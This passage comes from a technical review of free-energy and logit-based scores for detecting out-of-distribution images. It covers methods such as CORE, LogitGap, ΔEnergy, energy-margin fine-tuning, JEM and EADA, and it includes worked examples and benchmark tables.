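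Yang and colleagues say that logit scores capture only h∥. This is a good approximation when one class dominates, but the residual still affects the logits of the other classes. In the vision transformer they tested, the last layer may not discard the residual. The network has 768 features and 1,000 classes, so if W has full rank, the logits determine all the features. CORE still improved the AUROC from 79.3% to 84.3%. The gain was smallest for the ResNet-18, where the null space has at least 412 of the 512 dimensions. At least in the transformer, reducing a thousand logits to one number may therefore lose more information than the last layer does.

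For new classes that closely resemble the source classes, CORE improved on free energy in some networks but not others. With the ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, its AUROC was 77.4% on CIFAR-10, compared with 79.2% for free energy, and 79.3% on TinyImageNet, compared with 80.3%. With the Swin Transformer, CORE did better than free energy on all three sets of similar classes. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the residuals of very similar classes can point in the same direction. They also say the sum flags a picture when either part is abnormal, but very high confidence can cancel out an abnormal residual.

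Liang and colleagues take a different approach with LogitGap, which needs no labelled source pictures. In the formula for free energy, a high second logit makes a picture look more familiar. They observed that OOD pictures tend to have a lower top logit than source pictures but higher remaining logits, so LogitGap subtracts the remaining logits:

LogitGap(x) = largest logit − average of the other logits

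LogitGap is 10 for logits of (10, 0, 0) and 5 for (10, 10, 0), so the second picture now looks less familiar. Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change LogitGap, which removes the shift c(x) that cross-entropy leaves undetermined. The score equals K/(K − 1) times the difference between the largest logit and the mean logit, so in a network whose mean logit is always zero, it ranks pictures exactly as the largest logit does.

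In practice, Liang and colleagues average over only the highest-ranked logits, because those of the least likely classes add mostly noise. They use the top 20% of the classes, or choose how many to include using up to 100 source pictures and artificially distorted features. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-50, LogitGap had an average FPR95 of 34.9%, against 37.2% for softmax confidence and 48.3% for free energy. In the 2020 tests on a CIFAR-10 WideResNet, free energy had beaten softmax confidence by 18 points.

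They also tested CLIP, which was trained on images and text and can classify pictures without further training. It compares a picture with phrases such as "a photo of a dog", one for each class, and the similarity scores serve as logits. With ImageNet's classes as the source, LogitGap lowered the average FPR95 across three sets of new classes from free energy's 81.6% to 75.2%, which means it still accepted about three quarters of the unfamiliar pictures.

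Liang and colleagues' supporting theorem doesn't explain these results. It guarantees that LogitGap has no more false positives than softmax confidence if the softmax temperature exceeds 2(K − 1), which is 1,998 for a thousand classes. At such temperatures, the logarithm of softmax confidence is approximately a constant plus the difference between the largest and mean logits, divided by the temperature, so softmax confidence and the all-class version of LogitGap rank pictures almost identically.

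### New classes and new styles

To reject new classes but keep known classes in a new style, a score must respond to changes in class and ignore changes in style. In *△Energy*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this with CLIP on ImageNet. They randomly chose 40% of the classes as known and treated the rest as new. For the changed styles, they used pictures of the known classes from ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-V2, which include drawings and deliberately difficult photographs. The table gives the FPR95 in per cent.

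| Score | Ordinary known-class pictures against new classes | Known classes in changed styles against new classes |
|---|---|---|
| Free energy | 76.72 | 83.94 |
| Softmax confidence | 51.72 | 69.20 |
| ODIN | 51.71 | 61.25 |
| ΔEnergy | 46.40 | 67.16 |

ODIN is an older variant of softmax confidence that uses a temperature and slightly alters the input. Every score became worse at separating known objects from new ones when the known objects appeared in unusual styles. The AUROC fell from 76.9% to 67.2% for free energy and from 85.6% to 78.6% for softmax confidence.

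The comparison in the first column involves no deliberate change of style, so free energy's poor result there has another cause. Unlimited logits can't explain it either. CLIP's similarities are cosines between −1 and 1, and Zhu and colleagues divide them by 0.01, so every logit lies between −100 and 100. Clipping the activations with ReAct made the result worse, raising the FPR95 to 80.4%.

In this test, the new classes are missing only from the list of phrases. CLIP may well have learned about many of them from its original training data, so there's no reason to expect their pictures to have unusually low similarities overall. The relevant evidence is how well the best phrase fits compared with the others, which free energy mixes with the general level of the similarities.

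The ΔEnergy score of Zhu and colleagues removes most of the general level of the similarities. It sets the highest similarity to zero, recomputes the free energy and measures the increase. If the similarities are 0.30, 0.27 and 0.25, the logits are 30, 27 and 25. Replacing 30 with 0 raises the free energy by 2.93. Before the replacement, the top class has a softmax probability p of 0.947, and −log(1 − p) is also 2.93.

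The two numbers agree because removing the top class's exponential leaves a fraction 1 − p of the sum, and the replacement adds only exp(0) = 1, which is negligible next to exp(27). In this basic form, ΔEnergy therefore ranks pictures almost exactly as softmax confidence does. In the experiments, Zhu and colleagues made the replacement separately for each of the two highest similarities and averaged the results, so the second-highest probability also affects the score. Most of the improvement from 76.72% to 46.40% thus comes from returning to softmax probabilities, which reach 51.72% on their own. The rest comes from including the second class.

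They also prove that ΔEnergy is higher for a known-class picture than for a new-class one, but they assume that the known-class picture has the higher maximum similarity. The largest logit would already separate the two under that assumption, so the theorem doesn't cover the hard cases.

### Uncertainty about the label

The changes above all try to extract a better signal from a classifier. Li and colleagues argue that a classifier trained only on source classes is the wrong tool for detecting OOD inputs. Its logits show how strongly the evidence favours one of those classes over another, but training never required the network to determine whether a picture comes from the source distribution.

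A small network trained to tell cars from trucks in CIFAR-10 was tested on pictures of dogs. Its confidence when it labeled dogs as trucks had almost the same distribution as its confidence on real trucks, so no confidence threshold could separate the dogs from the trucks. Larger networks trained on ImageNet, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, made similar errors. They were often confident about striped textures, and every logit-based score was close to chance at detecting these images.

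The opposite error occurs when source pictures have several correct labels. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from more than one class, and the networks are less certain about them. When Li and colleagues compared only these photographs with pictures of new classes, the AUROC was around 60%. This problem should affect free energy less than softmax confidence, because two high logits lower free energy, but Li and colleagues report it for logit scores in general.

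Across 14 ImageNet models and three sets of OOD pictures, softmax confidence had an average FPR95 of 66.5%, and free energy's average was also above 60%. The same weakness appeared with BART, a language model fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Free energy accepted 95% of examples from a collection based on image captions, which is no better than guessing, and 88% from a question-answering collection. However, the image-caption collection uses the same three labels as the training data, so a user might want the model to accept and answer those examples.

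Even the exact density of the source data doesn't always give the best ranking for detecting OOD points. In one of their examples, source points follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and OOD points one with mean 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Ranking points by source density is the same as ranking them by distance from 0, and gives an AUROC of 85.5%. Ranking them by value, from lowest to highest, gives 92.1%, the best possible here. A point at −3 has a low source density and so ranks as highly unfamiliar, although it is far more likely to come from the source than from the OOD distribution. The best ranking depends on the OOD distribution, which the user usually doesn't know.

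Li and colleagues also tested several proposed remedies:

- Bayesian methods measure how uncertain the network is about its own weights. This uncertainty shrinks as source data accumulate, and in their experiment OOD detection became worse with more source data.
- An extra "none of these" class needs OOD examples in training. With cups and skyscrapers as the examples, a classifier of keyboards and porcupines learned to reject bottles and cans, but not hamsters and mice.
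- Training a CIFAR-10 network to be uncertain on a set of outliers improved the detection of most new classes, but cut accuracy on known classes under covariate shift by more than 10%.
- Larger models and more pre-training data helped, but a simple linear classifier trained with access to both source and OOD features still did better than the best detector.

They treat the linear classifier's error rate, which is over 5% even for the largest model, as a limit that no feature-based method could beat. This claim is too strong, because a nonlinear classifier might find differences that a linear one misses.

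CORE addresses part of the criticism, because it also checks whether a picture's features resemble those of source pictures in the predicted class. But Li and colleagues show that scores based on features can also fail. They trained a ResNet-18 on airplanes, cats and trucks, and found that the features of dogs overlapped almost entirely with those of cats. Mahalanobis distance, which uses the features directly, had an AUROC of only 53.7%. If the network hasn't learned features that distinguish dogs from cats, no score computed from its features can separate them.

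The argument applies most directly to softmax confidence. Free energy also reflects the overall level of the logits, which is separate from uncertainty about the label. But if a network's mean logit is zero, free energy can be calculated from the predicted probabilities alone, and the argument applies in full. The experiments show that every score has serious blind spots, although free energy has separated some pairs of datasets well.

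Li and colleagues also point out that designers try to build networks whose predictions stay the same under covariate shift, when only the look of a picture changes, for example because a hospital buys a new scanner. If they succeed, the shift will also be harder to detect through free energy.

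## Training a model so that free energy separates source from other data

Ordinary classifier training has no term for free energy, so any gap in free energy between source data and other data is a by-product. Researchers have tried to produce this gap deliberately in two ways. Some train the classifier to assign high free energy to images from outside the source. Others use only source data and train free energy to follow that data's density.

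### Two margins

Liu and colleagues take a trained classifier and fine-tune it on labelled source images together with unlabelled outliers, which are images that stand in for whatever unfamiliar inputs the model may meet later. The loss is:

loss = cross-entropy on source images + λ × energy loss

energy loss = average of [max(0, F(x) − m_in)]² over source images + average of [max(0, m_out − F(x))]² over outliers

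A source image adds nothing to the energy loss if its free energy is at or below the margin m_in, and an outlier adds nothing if its free energy is at or above m_out. Otherwise, an image's loss grows with the square of its free energy's distance from the margin. Liu and colleagues set λ to 0.1.

The paper's appendix gives the best margins as m_in = −23 for CIFAR-10 and −27 for CIFAR-100, with m_out = −5 for both. The main text swaps the candidate values, listing −3, −5 and −7 for m_in and −15 to −27 for m_out. With m_in = −5 and m_out = −23, every image with a free energy between −23 and −5 would have zero energy loss, whether it was a source image or an outlier, so fine-tuning would do very little.

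Before fine-tuning, the CIFAR-10 photograph from the softmax comparison has a free energy of −11.19, and the house number, used here as an outlier, has −7.11. With margins of −23 for source data and −5 for outliers, the photograph is 11.81 above its margin and adds 139.5 to the energy loss. The house number is 2.11 below its margin and adds 4.5. The total is 143.9, or 14.4 after multiplying by λ. A confident, correct prediction has a cross-entropy close to zero, so the energy loss makes up most of the training loss at first. Lowering the photograph's free energy by a small amount reduces the loss more than five times as much as raising the house number's by the same amount.

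The network could satisfy both margins by shifting all of an image's logits equally. Adding 11.81 to each of the photograph's logits and subtracting 2.11 from each of the house number's would reduce the energy loss to zero without changing any class probability. Separating the free energies therefore needn't interfere with classification, and in practice it barely changed the test error, which went from 5.16% to 4.87% on CIFAR-10 and from 24.04% to 24.58% on CIFAR-100.

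The same algebra suggests that, after fine-tuning, free energy can work as a separate detector that shares its network with the classifier and is trained to tell source images from a particular set of outliers. The loss does not require free energy to resemble a density.

### Comparison with Outlier Exposure

Outlier Exposure, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2019, also fine-tunes on outliers, but it trains the network to give an outlier the same softmax probability for every class, so 10% each if there are ten classes. Unlike the energy loss, this restricts what the classifier may predict for outliers.

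Liu and colleagues fine-tuned their WideResNets for ten epochs with the energy loss and, for comparison, with Outlier Exposure. The outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection scraped from the web, after they removed the pictures also in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Fine-tuning with the energy loss took about six minutes on one graphics processor. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the average FPR95 to 3.32%, compared with 8.53% for Outlier Exposure and 33.01% for free energy before fine-tuning. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 47.55%, 58.10% and 73.60%, respectively.

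The results that make up the CIFAR-100 average differ widely between test sets. The table gives the FPR95 in per cent. For comparison, it includes Mahalanobis distance, which uses the original network and no collection of outliers.

| OOD images | Outlier Exposure | Free energy after fine-tuning | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 61.1 | 57.0 | 39.4 |
| SVHN | 65.9 | 29.0 | 57.5 |
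| Places365 | 57.9 | 51.2 | 88.8 |
| LSUN-Crop | 21.9 | 16.0 | 91.2 |
| LSUN-Resize | 69.4 | 64.8 | 21.2 |
| iSUN | 72.4 | 67.2 | 26.1 |

Fine-tuned free energy beat Outlier Exposure on all six sets, by an average of 10.6 points, but 58% of the total gain came from the house-number images. The average gain on the other five sets was 5.3 points. Mahalanobis distance did much better than either method on textures, LSUN-Resize and iSUN, so the original network's features contained information that the logits still lacked after training with outliers.

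There are other reasons to treat the exact margin with some caution. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned each model once, with a single random seed. They chose m_in and m_out by the FPR95 on a validation set, and measuring FPR95 requires OOD images. The comparison also seems to change both the training objective and the score, because the Outlier Exposure networks use softmax confidence as their score. Still, a drop from 33% to 3% on CIFAR-10 is far too large to be explained by the choice of seed. It's less clear how much of the drop depends on the outliers, since a collection of that size presumably contains plenty of scenes, textures and numbers, as the test sets do.

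### The choice of outliers

Wu and colleagues tested this dependence. Their source was KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters, and their OOD images were the handwritten digits of MNIST. Before fine-tuning, free energy had an AUROC of 89.6%. Fine-tuning with the colour photographs of CIFAR-10 as outliers raised it only to 91.4%, while using EMNIST, an extension of MNIST to handwritten letters, raised it to 99.8%. Training on outliers that closely resemble the OOD test images is close to training on the test images themselves, and someone who doesn't know what unfamiliar inputs will look like can't count on having such outliers.

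ImageNet-style outliers greatly improved the apple-leaf classifier's detection of cars, textures and flowers, but all three are more like ImageNet pictures than like apple leaves. The outliers were therefore a fairly good sample of the test data, so this result is not a clear counterexample. Leaves of another plant, or a disease missing from the training data, would test that classifier better.

Wu and colleagues avoid collecting outliers by making them from the source images. They cut out patches, blur the image, add noise, rotate it, shuffle its pieces or reduce it to its edges. The result depends strongly on which alteration is used. The table gives the AUROC in per cent after fine-tuning a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 on one kind of altered copy at a time.

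| Altered copies used as outliers | MNIST | SVHN | Average of six OOD sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before fine-tuning) | 94.3 | 91.8 | 90.0 |
| Noise | 85.5 | 87.8 | 88.0 |
| Blur | 97.2 | 99.8 | 93.9 |
| Cut-out patches | 99.9 | 93.3 | 94.0 |
| Rotation | 97.5 | 99.2 | 95.8 |
| All six kinds | 99.0 | 99.3 | 96.3 |

Noise made detection worse on average, although it helped with textures. Blur worked best for house numbers, and cut-out patches worked best for MNIST. Using all six kinds together gave the best average, so it is the sensible choice if the OOD data are unknown.

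A rotated or blurred cat is still a cat, so training on these outliers raises free energy on known classes under covariate shift. The table can't show this drawback. If the detector is meant to reject only new classes, a camera slightly out of focus could cause constant false alarms.

The altered copies can also be too similar to the OOD data or too different from it. When CIFAR-100 was the source and CIFAR-10 supplied the OOD images, fine-tuning a ResNet-18 lowered the AUROC from 79.1% to 75.2%. Wu and colleagues suggest that some altered CIFAR-100 images overlap with CIFAR-10 images because the two datasets look so similar. With a ResNet-50, the same procedure raised the AUROC from 82.3% to 94.6%, which they attribute to better features. This is plausible, though any overlap between the images would be the same for both networks.

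They support the method with a theorem. Suppose x is a source input, x⁺ an altered one and x′ an OOD one, each represented by the features that enter a linear last layer. If every class's weight vector has length at most B, the free energies of two inputs differ by at most B times the distance between them. So if the free energy of x⁺ exceeds that of x by more than B‖x′ − x⁺‖ + γ, the free energy of x′ must exceed that of x by more than γ.

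This is correct, but it depends almost entirely on the assumption. The same limit on how fast free energy can change applies between x and x⁺, so the assumption can hold only if x⁺ lies closer to the OOD input than to the source input. The theorem therefore covers only OOD inputs that resemble an altered copy. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption may fail for a trained classifier and treat satisfying it as a goal of the fine-tuning.

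### A loss on differences

Wu and colleagues also object to the energy loss itself. Because log Z changes during fine-tuning, lowering F(x) on source images need not raise their density p(x). They plot an estimate of Z that fluctuates widely during fine-tuning.

The objection is sound if the aim is to fit a density, although the plotted quantity is a sum over only the images in a benchmark, which are a tiny and unrepresentative part of all possible images. Liu and colleagues instead wanted a gap between two groups of images, and fixed margins can produce one however Z changes.

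The proposed replacement depends only on the difference between an altered image and a source image:

loss = −log σ((F(x_altered) − F(x_source))/β)

Here σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets the scale. With β = 10 and free energies of −11.19 for the source image and −7.11 for the altered one, the difference is 4.08 and the loss is 0.51. If the free energies move to −23 and −5, the difference is 18 and the loss falls to 0.15. The loss never reaches zero, so training can always lower it by widening the gap.

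Adding the same number to every free energy doesn't change this loss, so log Z drops out, but the overall level can drift. Liu and colleagues had tried a similar loss, max(0, F(x_source) − F(x_outlier) + m), and found that the difference was stable but the values didn't settle, so they chose two separate margins. The drift is mostly an inconvenience for a detector, because one can set the threshold after training.

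On CIFAR-10, the two losses performed almost identically, with average AUROCs of 96.2% for the margins and 96.3% for the differences, so any change in log Z during fine-tuning did no visible harm. On CIFAR-100, the margins reached 83.3% and the differences 88.0%, which Wu and colleagues take as evidence that training shouldn't ignore log Z. But the version with differences also used a learning rate ten times as high and a larger weight on its energy loss. Running both losses over the same range of settings would show how much of the improvement comes from the formula.

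### Fitting a density with the model's own samples

A density model needs no outliers, because it can generate its own. The method follows from log p(x) = −F(x) − log Z. Changing the network's weights changes both terms, and the gradient with respect to the weights works out as:

gradient of log p(x) = average of the gradient of F(x′) over samples x′ from the model − gradient of F(x)

A training step that raises log p(x) therefore lowers free energy on a source image and raises it on images to which the model assigns high probability. When the model's samples have the same distribution as the source data, the two effects cancel on average, so the expected update is zero.

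If only two images, a and b, are possible and their free energies are 0 and 1, the model gives them probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. If each makes up half of the training data, a maximum-likelihood step raises the free energy of a and lowers that of b, both in proportion to the 0.23 difference between the image's probability under the model and its share of the data. The step can therefore raise the free energy of a training image if the model overestimates how common that image is. Fine-tuning with margins never corrects such errors.

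The hard part is drawing samples from the model. Langevin sampling starts from some image, often pure noise, and repeats the following step:

new x = x − (α/2) × slope of F at x + random noise with variance α

The slope term moves the image towards lower free energy, and the noise stops it from settling at the bottom. For example, if x is a single number with F(x) = x²/2 and α = 0.1, the slope at x = 3 is 3, so one step from there leads to 2.85 plus noise with a standard deviation of about 0.32. Every run would end at 0 without noise, but with noise and small steps x keeps moving, and its long-run values closely follow the density exp(−F(x))/Z, which here is a normal distribution around 0.

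The Joint Energy-based Model (JEM) of Grathwohl and colleagues applies this to an ordinary classifier. The loss at each training step is the cross-entropy on a batch of labelled images, plus the average free energy of source images minus that of sampled images. The sampler runs for 20 steps at a time, starting from noise with 5% probability and otherwise from one of 10,000 stored earlier samples.

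Their sampler only roughly follows the formula. It moves by the full slope, which under the formula would require noise with a standard deviation of 1.41, but it adds noise of only 0.01. It therefore does little more than move downhill, and its samples gather near the low points of F far more than true samples from the model would. Grathwohl and colleagues describe such samplers as biased but faster. Because of this bias, the free energy JEM learns isn't exactly minus the log density.

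Training a JEM also took about 36 hours on one graphics processor, compared with six minutes for fine-tuning with outliers. Runs regularly diverged, and Grathwohl and colleagues then restarted them with lower learning rates or stronger regularisation. The trained model classified 92.9% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 95.8% for a standard WideResNet. But its confidence matched its accuracy much better on CIFAR-100, and it was harder to fool with small adversarial changes.

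### JEM's density as a detector

The table gives the AUROC in per cent for several scores with CIFAR-10 as the source. The JEM results come from Grathwohl and colleagues, and the ordinary classifier results from Liu and colleagues.

| Model and score | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEM, density | 67 | 67 | 75 |
| JEM, softmax confidence | 89 | 87 | 79 |
| JEM, steepness of the density | 83 | 82 | 79 |
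| Ordinary classifier, free energy | 91 | 87 | 78 |
| Ordinary classifier, free energy after fine-tuning with outliers | 99 | 94 | 100 |

The earlier comparison with the ordinary classifier counts against the idea that free energy works because it tracks density, but it was between different networks with different training. In the top two rows, both scores come from the same logits of the same network. JEM trained the overall level of those logits to represent density. Softmax confidence, which ignores that level, was still a better guide than density to whether an image was familiar, by 22 points on house numbers and 20 on CIFAR-100.

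This could mean that density is the wrong thing to measure, or that JEM measures it badly. The sampler gives some reason to suspect that JEM measures it badly, but Grathwohl and colleagues favour a version of the first explanation. In high dimensions, samples may almost never fall near the points with the highest density, because the region around those points is so small. For a normal distribution over 3,072 numbers, each with a standard deviation of 1, the density is highest at zero, yet practically every sample lies about 55 units from zero.

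They therefore propose to score an image by how steeply the log density changes around it, reasoning that a high but isolated peak should have steep sides. This improved JEM's results on all three test sets, as the third row shows. The argument for the score is weaker than the results, because in the example of the normal distribution the slope at zero is exactly zero, so the new score also ranks that very atypical point as the most familiar.

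Fine-tuning with outliers, which trains free energy for detection, gave by far the best figures in the table. The attempt to make free energy a better density estimate worsened detection. Both results can be explained without claiming that free energy measures density.

### What energy models learn from pixels and labels

In *On Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models*, Elflein, Charpentier and colleagues (2021) asked whether energy-based density models detect OOD data better than normalizing flows such as Glow, which transform the input through a chain of invertible steps so that its density can be computed exactly. They trained the energy-based models in three ways: with Langevin samples, with samples from a second network that learns to imitate the energy model, and with score matching, which fits the slopes of the log density and needs no samples from the model.

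The source data were CIFAR-10, pictures of clothing (FashionMNIST) and two tables of measurements. On average, the energy models trained with Langevin samples scored 11.9% higher than the flows, those trained with the second network scored 4.3% higher, and those trained with score matching scored 4.3% lower. Elflein and colleagues conclude that energy models have no consistent advantage.

The study used the area under the precision-recall curve, not AUROC. With equal numbers of source and OOD inputs, guessing scores 50% on either measure, but the lowest possible area under the precision-recall curve is 30.7%, when every OOD input ranks as more familiar than every source input. Several of the study's results are exactly 30.69%, so the image test sets were evidently balanced.

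The study also included the free energy of an ordinary classifier, and on average all three kinds of energy model beat it by a wide margin, from 36% to 63%. That seems to contradict the JEM comparison. The details make it less surprising. On the two tables of measurements, the classifier scored about 33%, close to a complete reversal if those sets were balanced as well, and such low scores turn into enormous relative improvements. On CIFAR-10, the picture was mixed:

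| Score, with CIFAR-10 as source | CIFAR-100 | CelebA | LSUN | SVHN | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, free energy | 62.8 | 64.5 | 65.2 | 47.5 | 39.2 |
| Energy model on pixels, Langevin samples | 50.5 | 43.9 | 54.4 | 60.7 | 76.2 |
| Energy model on the classifier's features, Langevin samples | 77.9 | 66.2 | 80.6 | 97.4 | 98.6 |

The classifier did better than the pixel model on three sets and worse on two, where the pixel model's results varied widely between runs. The classifier was a small ten-layer network, and its free energy detected house numbers no better than chance, whereas the larger network used by Liu and colleagues did well on them. Elflein and colleagues report choosing between models by their results on OOD validation data, but they used accuracy to decide when to stop training the classifier, so the averages probably overstate how well the energy models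 perform.

The kind of input made the largest difference. Training an energy model on the classifier's features instead of raw pixels raised the score on natural OOD images by 54% on average. The scores in the bottom row of the table are better than those of the classifier's free energy on all five sets. So a density can be a good detection score if it describes features a network has learned for telling classes apart. Those features held more information about familiarity than the logits did, as the studies of apple leaves and sentences also found.

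Adding labels during training, as JEM does, had less consistent effects. Elflein and colleagues report an average gain of about 30% on natural OOD data, which they attribute to more meaningful features, but the gains came mainly from the clothing images and tabular data. On CIFAR-10, the effect of labels was −11%, +7% and −1% for the three training methods. Their evidence for supervision is therefore strongest when labels are used to learn the features first and the energy model is trained afterwards.

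Labels made detection worse for noise, single-colour images and other artificial inputs, by 12% on average. The more weight the cross-entropy had in training, the faster the model's density grew with distance from the training data. This is the same problem of very large logits, and it affected even the energy model on features. That model separated house numbers from CIFAR-10 almost perfectly when their pixel values had the usual scaling. When Elflein and colleagues left the house numbers unscaled, with values from 0 to 255, it scored 30.69%, which means it ranked the two datasets in completely the wrong order.

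Adding narrow layers after each block of the network, to compress its features to a fifth of their size, also improved detection on natural images for all three training methods. The improvement on CIFAR-10 was 15% to 20%. Elflein and colleagues suggest that compression forces the network to drop details that all natural images share.

One test of this idea used artificial noise images of varying smoothness. An energy model trained on clothing pictures without labels gave smoother noise a higher density, although none of the noise depicted an object. Smoothness did not affect the density under a model trained with labels. In another test, clothing pictures were altered step by step to increase their density. The garments became almost unrecognisable under the model trained without labels but mostly kept their shape under the one trained with labels.

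This helps to explain why JEM's density is a weak detector. A density over pixels has to account for everything in a picture, much of which is smoothness and local texture, and a house number may look ordinary in those respects. A classifier's free energy detects house numbers better because it responds to a much narrower set of features.

### Larger energy models

Energy models trained with their own samples stayed small for years because sampling large images was slow and training became unstable. *Scaling Transformer Energy-Based Models for High Quality Image Synthesis* (Lee, Gladstone and Du, 2026) avoids much of this problem by working on compressed images. A frozen autoencoder, a network trained to compress and restore images, turns a 256 by 256 pixel image into 4,096 numbers, 48 times fewer than in the original. A transformer assigns an energy to the compressed image, and both training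 and Langevin sampling use this compressed form.

The likelihood gradient depends only on differences in energy, so the overall level can drift. To limit this, Lee and colleagues penalise large energies of either sign. They also train the transformer so that its features on real images match those of a large vision model. This gives the energy model some knowledge of what pictures contain that it doesn't have to learn through a scalar energy.

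The largest model generates ImageNet pictures about as well as good diffusion models, which produce images by removing noise step by step. Its detection results are more modest. The table compares its AUROC, in per cent, with that of three diffusion or flow-matching models, using ImageNet as the source.

| OOD images | Energy model | DiT | SiT | SiT with aligned features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 90.4 | 77.7 | 73.3 | 78.0 |
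| Textures | 68.7 | 43.9 | 42.6 | 43.8 |
| Places365 | 63.6 | 66.9 | 62.1 | 48.1 |
| SUN | 64.0 | 50.5 | 51.3 | 50.0 |
| Average | 71.7 | 59.8 | 57.3 | 54.9 |

The energy model is clearly the best of the four on average, and it computes its score in a single pass, while the others need an additional procedure. But the other three are weak baselines, often performing close to chance. Lee and colleagues include no classifier in this comparison. In tests by Yang and colleagues, the free energy of an ordinary ImageNet ResNet-50 averaged 82% over eight sets of OOD images. The comparison is rough because the sets differ, but it gives no sign that a much better generator detects OOD images better than a plain classifier.

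These results also don't isolate the benefit of aligning a model's features with those of a vision model. In the table, SiT with aligned features is slightly worse at detection on average than SiT without them. Isolating the benefit would require training an energy model with and without alignment and testing both on the same OOD images. Lee and colleagues made that comparison for the quality of generated images, which alignment improved greatly.

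*Learning Through Energy Refinement and Manifold Projection* (Zemouri, 2026) combines an energy model with an autoencoder differently, on the much simpler MNIST digits. Each cycle runs ten Langevin steps, passes the result through the autoencoder to make it look more like a digit, and runs ten more steps. The two networks train together on the resulting samples.

The average energy rose as more of a digit was hidden, from 3.1 with the central 20% hidden to 6.9 with 30% and 11.0 with half. For OOD detection, Zemouri reports AUROCs between 96.8% and 98.4% in the three best cases, with an FPR95 between 15.8% and 1.2%. These are the best scores reached at any point during training, so picking the same moment in practice would require OOD examples. Zemouri also doesn't identify the OOD images in the text, which makes the figures hard to compare with other results.

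The versions of the model that detected OOD images best often did not generate the best digits. Choosing the version with the largest energy gap between training images and generated ones led to poor digits, and in some runs the model produced only a few kinds of digit. The individual runs don't support the link Zemouri sees between very low energies on the stored samples and good detection. The run with the lowest energy, −5.02, had one of the lowest AUROCs.

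## Choosing which target examples to label

A detector rejects pictures with high free energy, but a person can instead label some of them to train the classifier. This is one approach to active domain adaptation, which starts from a labelled source dataset and an unlabelled target dataset with the same classes. The labelling budget is small, often 5% of the target pictures, so the problem is choosing which ones to label.

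Ordinary active learning assumes that the labelled and unlabelled data have the same distribution, and it favours pictures that the model is uncertain about or that differ from one another. Under a shift, the model should also learn from the labels what is new about the target. Xie and colleagues use free energy to find pictures that can help it do so.

### EADA's selection rule

Xie and colleagues call their method Energy-based Active Domain Adaptation (EADA). It works as follows:

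1. Train the network on the source pictures and on any target pictures labelled so far. The loss is cross-entropy plus a term that lowers the free energy of unlabelled target pictures.
2. Compute the free energy of every unlabelled target picture and keep the half with the highest values.
3. For each picture kept, subtract the second-lowest energy from the lowest: U(x) = E(x, best label) − E(x, second-best label).
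4. Have a person label the 2% of these pictures with the largest U.
5. Continue training with the new labels, and repeat from step 2 in a later epoch.

Each round labels 2% of half the target examples, or 1% of the target, so five rounds use up a 5% budget. On VisDA-2017, the first round keeps 27,694 photographs and labels about 554 of them, and all five rounds together label about 2,770.

Here is an invented target of four photographs, from which the method has to choose one:

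| Photograph | Energies of cat, dog, airplane | Free energy | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −9.0, −8.8, 0 | −9.60 | −0.2 |
| B | −8.0, −1.0, 0 | −8.00 | −7.0 |
| C | −4.0, −3.5, −1.0 | −4.50 | −0.5 |
| D | −3.0, 1.0, 2.0 | −3.02 | −4.0 |

The free energy filter keeps C and D. U is never positive, because the lowest energy can't exceed the second-lowest, and it is zero when the two best labels tie. The largest U is therefore the one closest to zero, so the method selects C. Choosing the smallest U would instead select D, for which "cat" has clearly lower energy than any other label.

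U alone would have selected A, whose top two labels have the closest scores but whose free energy is low. Free energy alone would have selected D. Adding the same constant to all of a picture's logits changes its free energy but not its U.

### Accuracy at a 5% budget

Xie and colleagues tested EADA on three collections. Office-Home has 65 classes of everyday objects in four styles, including clip art and product photographs, giving twelve source-target pairs. Office-31 has 31 classes, with images from three sources. The table gives the average percentage accuracy on the target over five runs.

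| Method | VisDA-2017 | Office-Home | Office-31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source labels only | 44.7 | 58.3 | 80.0 |
| Random choice | 78.1 | 65.8 | 86.7 |
| Smallest gap between the top two probabilities | 81.3 | 68.2 | 88.9 |
| CLUE | 85.2 | 72.5 | 89.5 |
| EADA | 88.3 | 76.7 | 93.2 |

CLUE, from *Active Domain Adaptation via Clustering Uncertainty-weighted Embeddings* (2020), groups the target pictures into clusters, giving uncertain pictures more weight, and labels a picture near the centre of each cluster. EADA selects pictures faster because it only sorts scores. One round on VisDA took EADA 0.9 seconds and CLUE 2.9 minutes.

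On VisDA, most of the improvement comes from having target labels, however they are chosen. Labelling randomly chosen pictures raises accuracy by 33.4 points, about three quarters of EADA's 43.6-point gain. Choosing pictures carefully matters more on Office-Home, where random choice raises accuracy by 7.5 points and EADA raises it by 18.4.

These figures compare whole methods, including their training. EADA trains on the unlabelled target pictures through its extra loss term, and Xie and colleagues copied some of the baseline results from an earlier paper. The lead over CLUE therefore doesn't measure how much better free energy is at choosing pictures.

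### The contribution of the free energy filter

Xie and colleagues varied the share of pictures that the filter keeps, but always labelled 1% of the target per round. This is a better test because the training stays the same.

| Share kept by the free energy filter | VisDA-2017 | Office-Home | Office-31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (U alone) | 86.6 | 74.7 | 90.8 |
| 50% | 88.3 | 76.7 | 93.2 |
| 10% | 87.2 | 76.2 | 91.9 |
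| 1% (free energy alone) | 85.7 | 72.6 | 90.4 |

Filtering by free energy first improves on U alone by 1.7 to 2.4 points. Free energy on its own is the worst criterion on all three collections, so it is useful for narrowing the candidates before applying another criterion. Keeping half of the candidates worked best on all three, but comparing several shares on a new target would be difficult because each would require different labels. The exact share doesn't seem to matter much, though.

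U alone also beat the baseline that compares the top two probabilities, by 5.3 points on VisDA and 6.5 on Office-Home. U is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities and the baseline uses their difference, but both favor examples where the two are nearly equal, so most of this gain probably comes from EADA's training. The free energy filter accounts for only 1.7 points of EADA's total 7.0-point lead over this baseline on VisDA.

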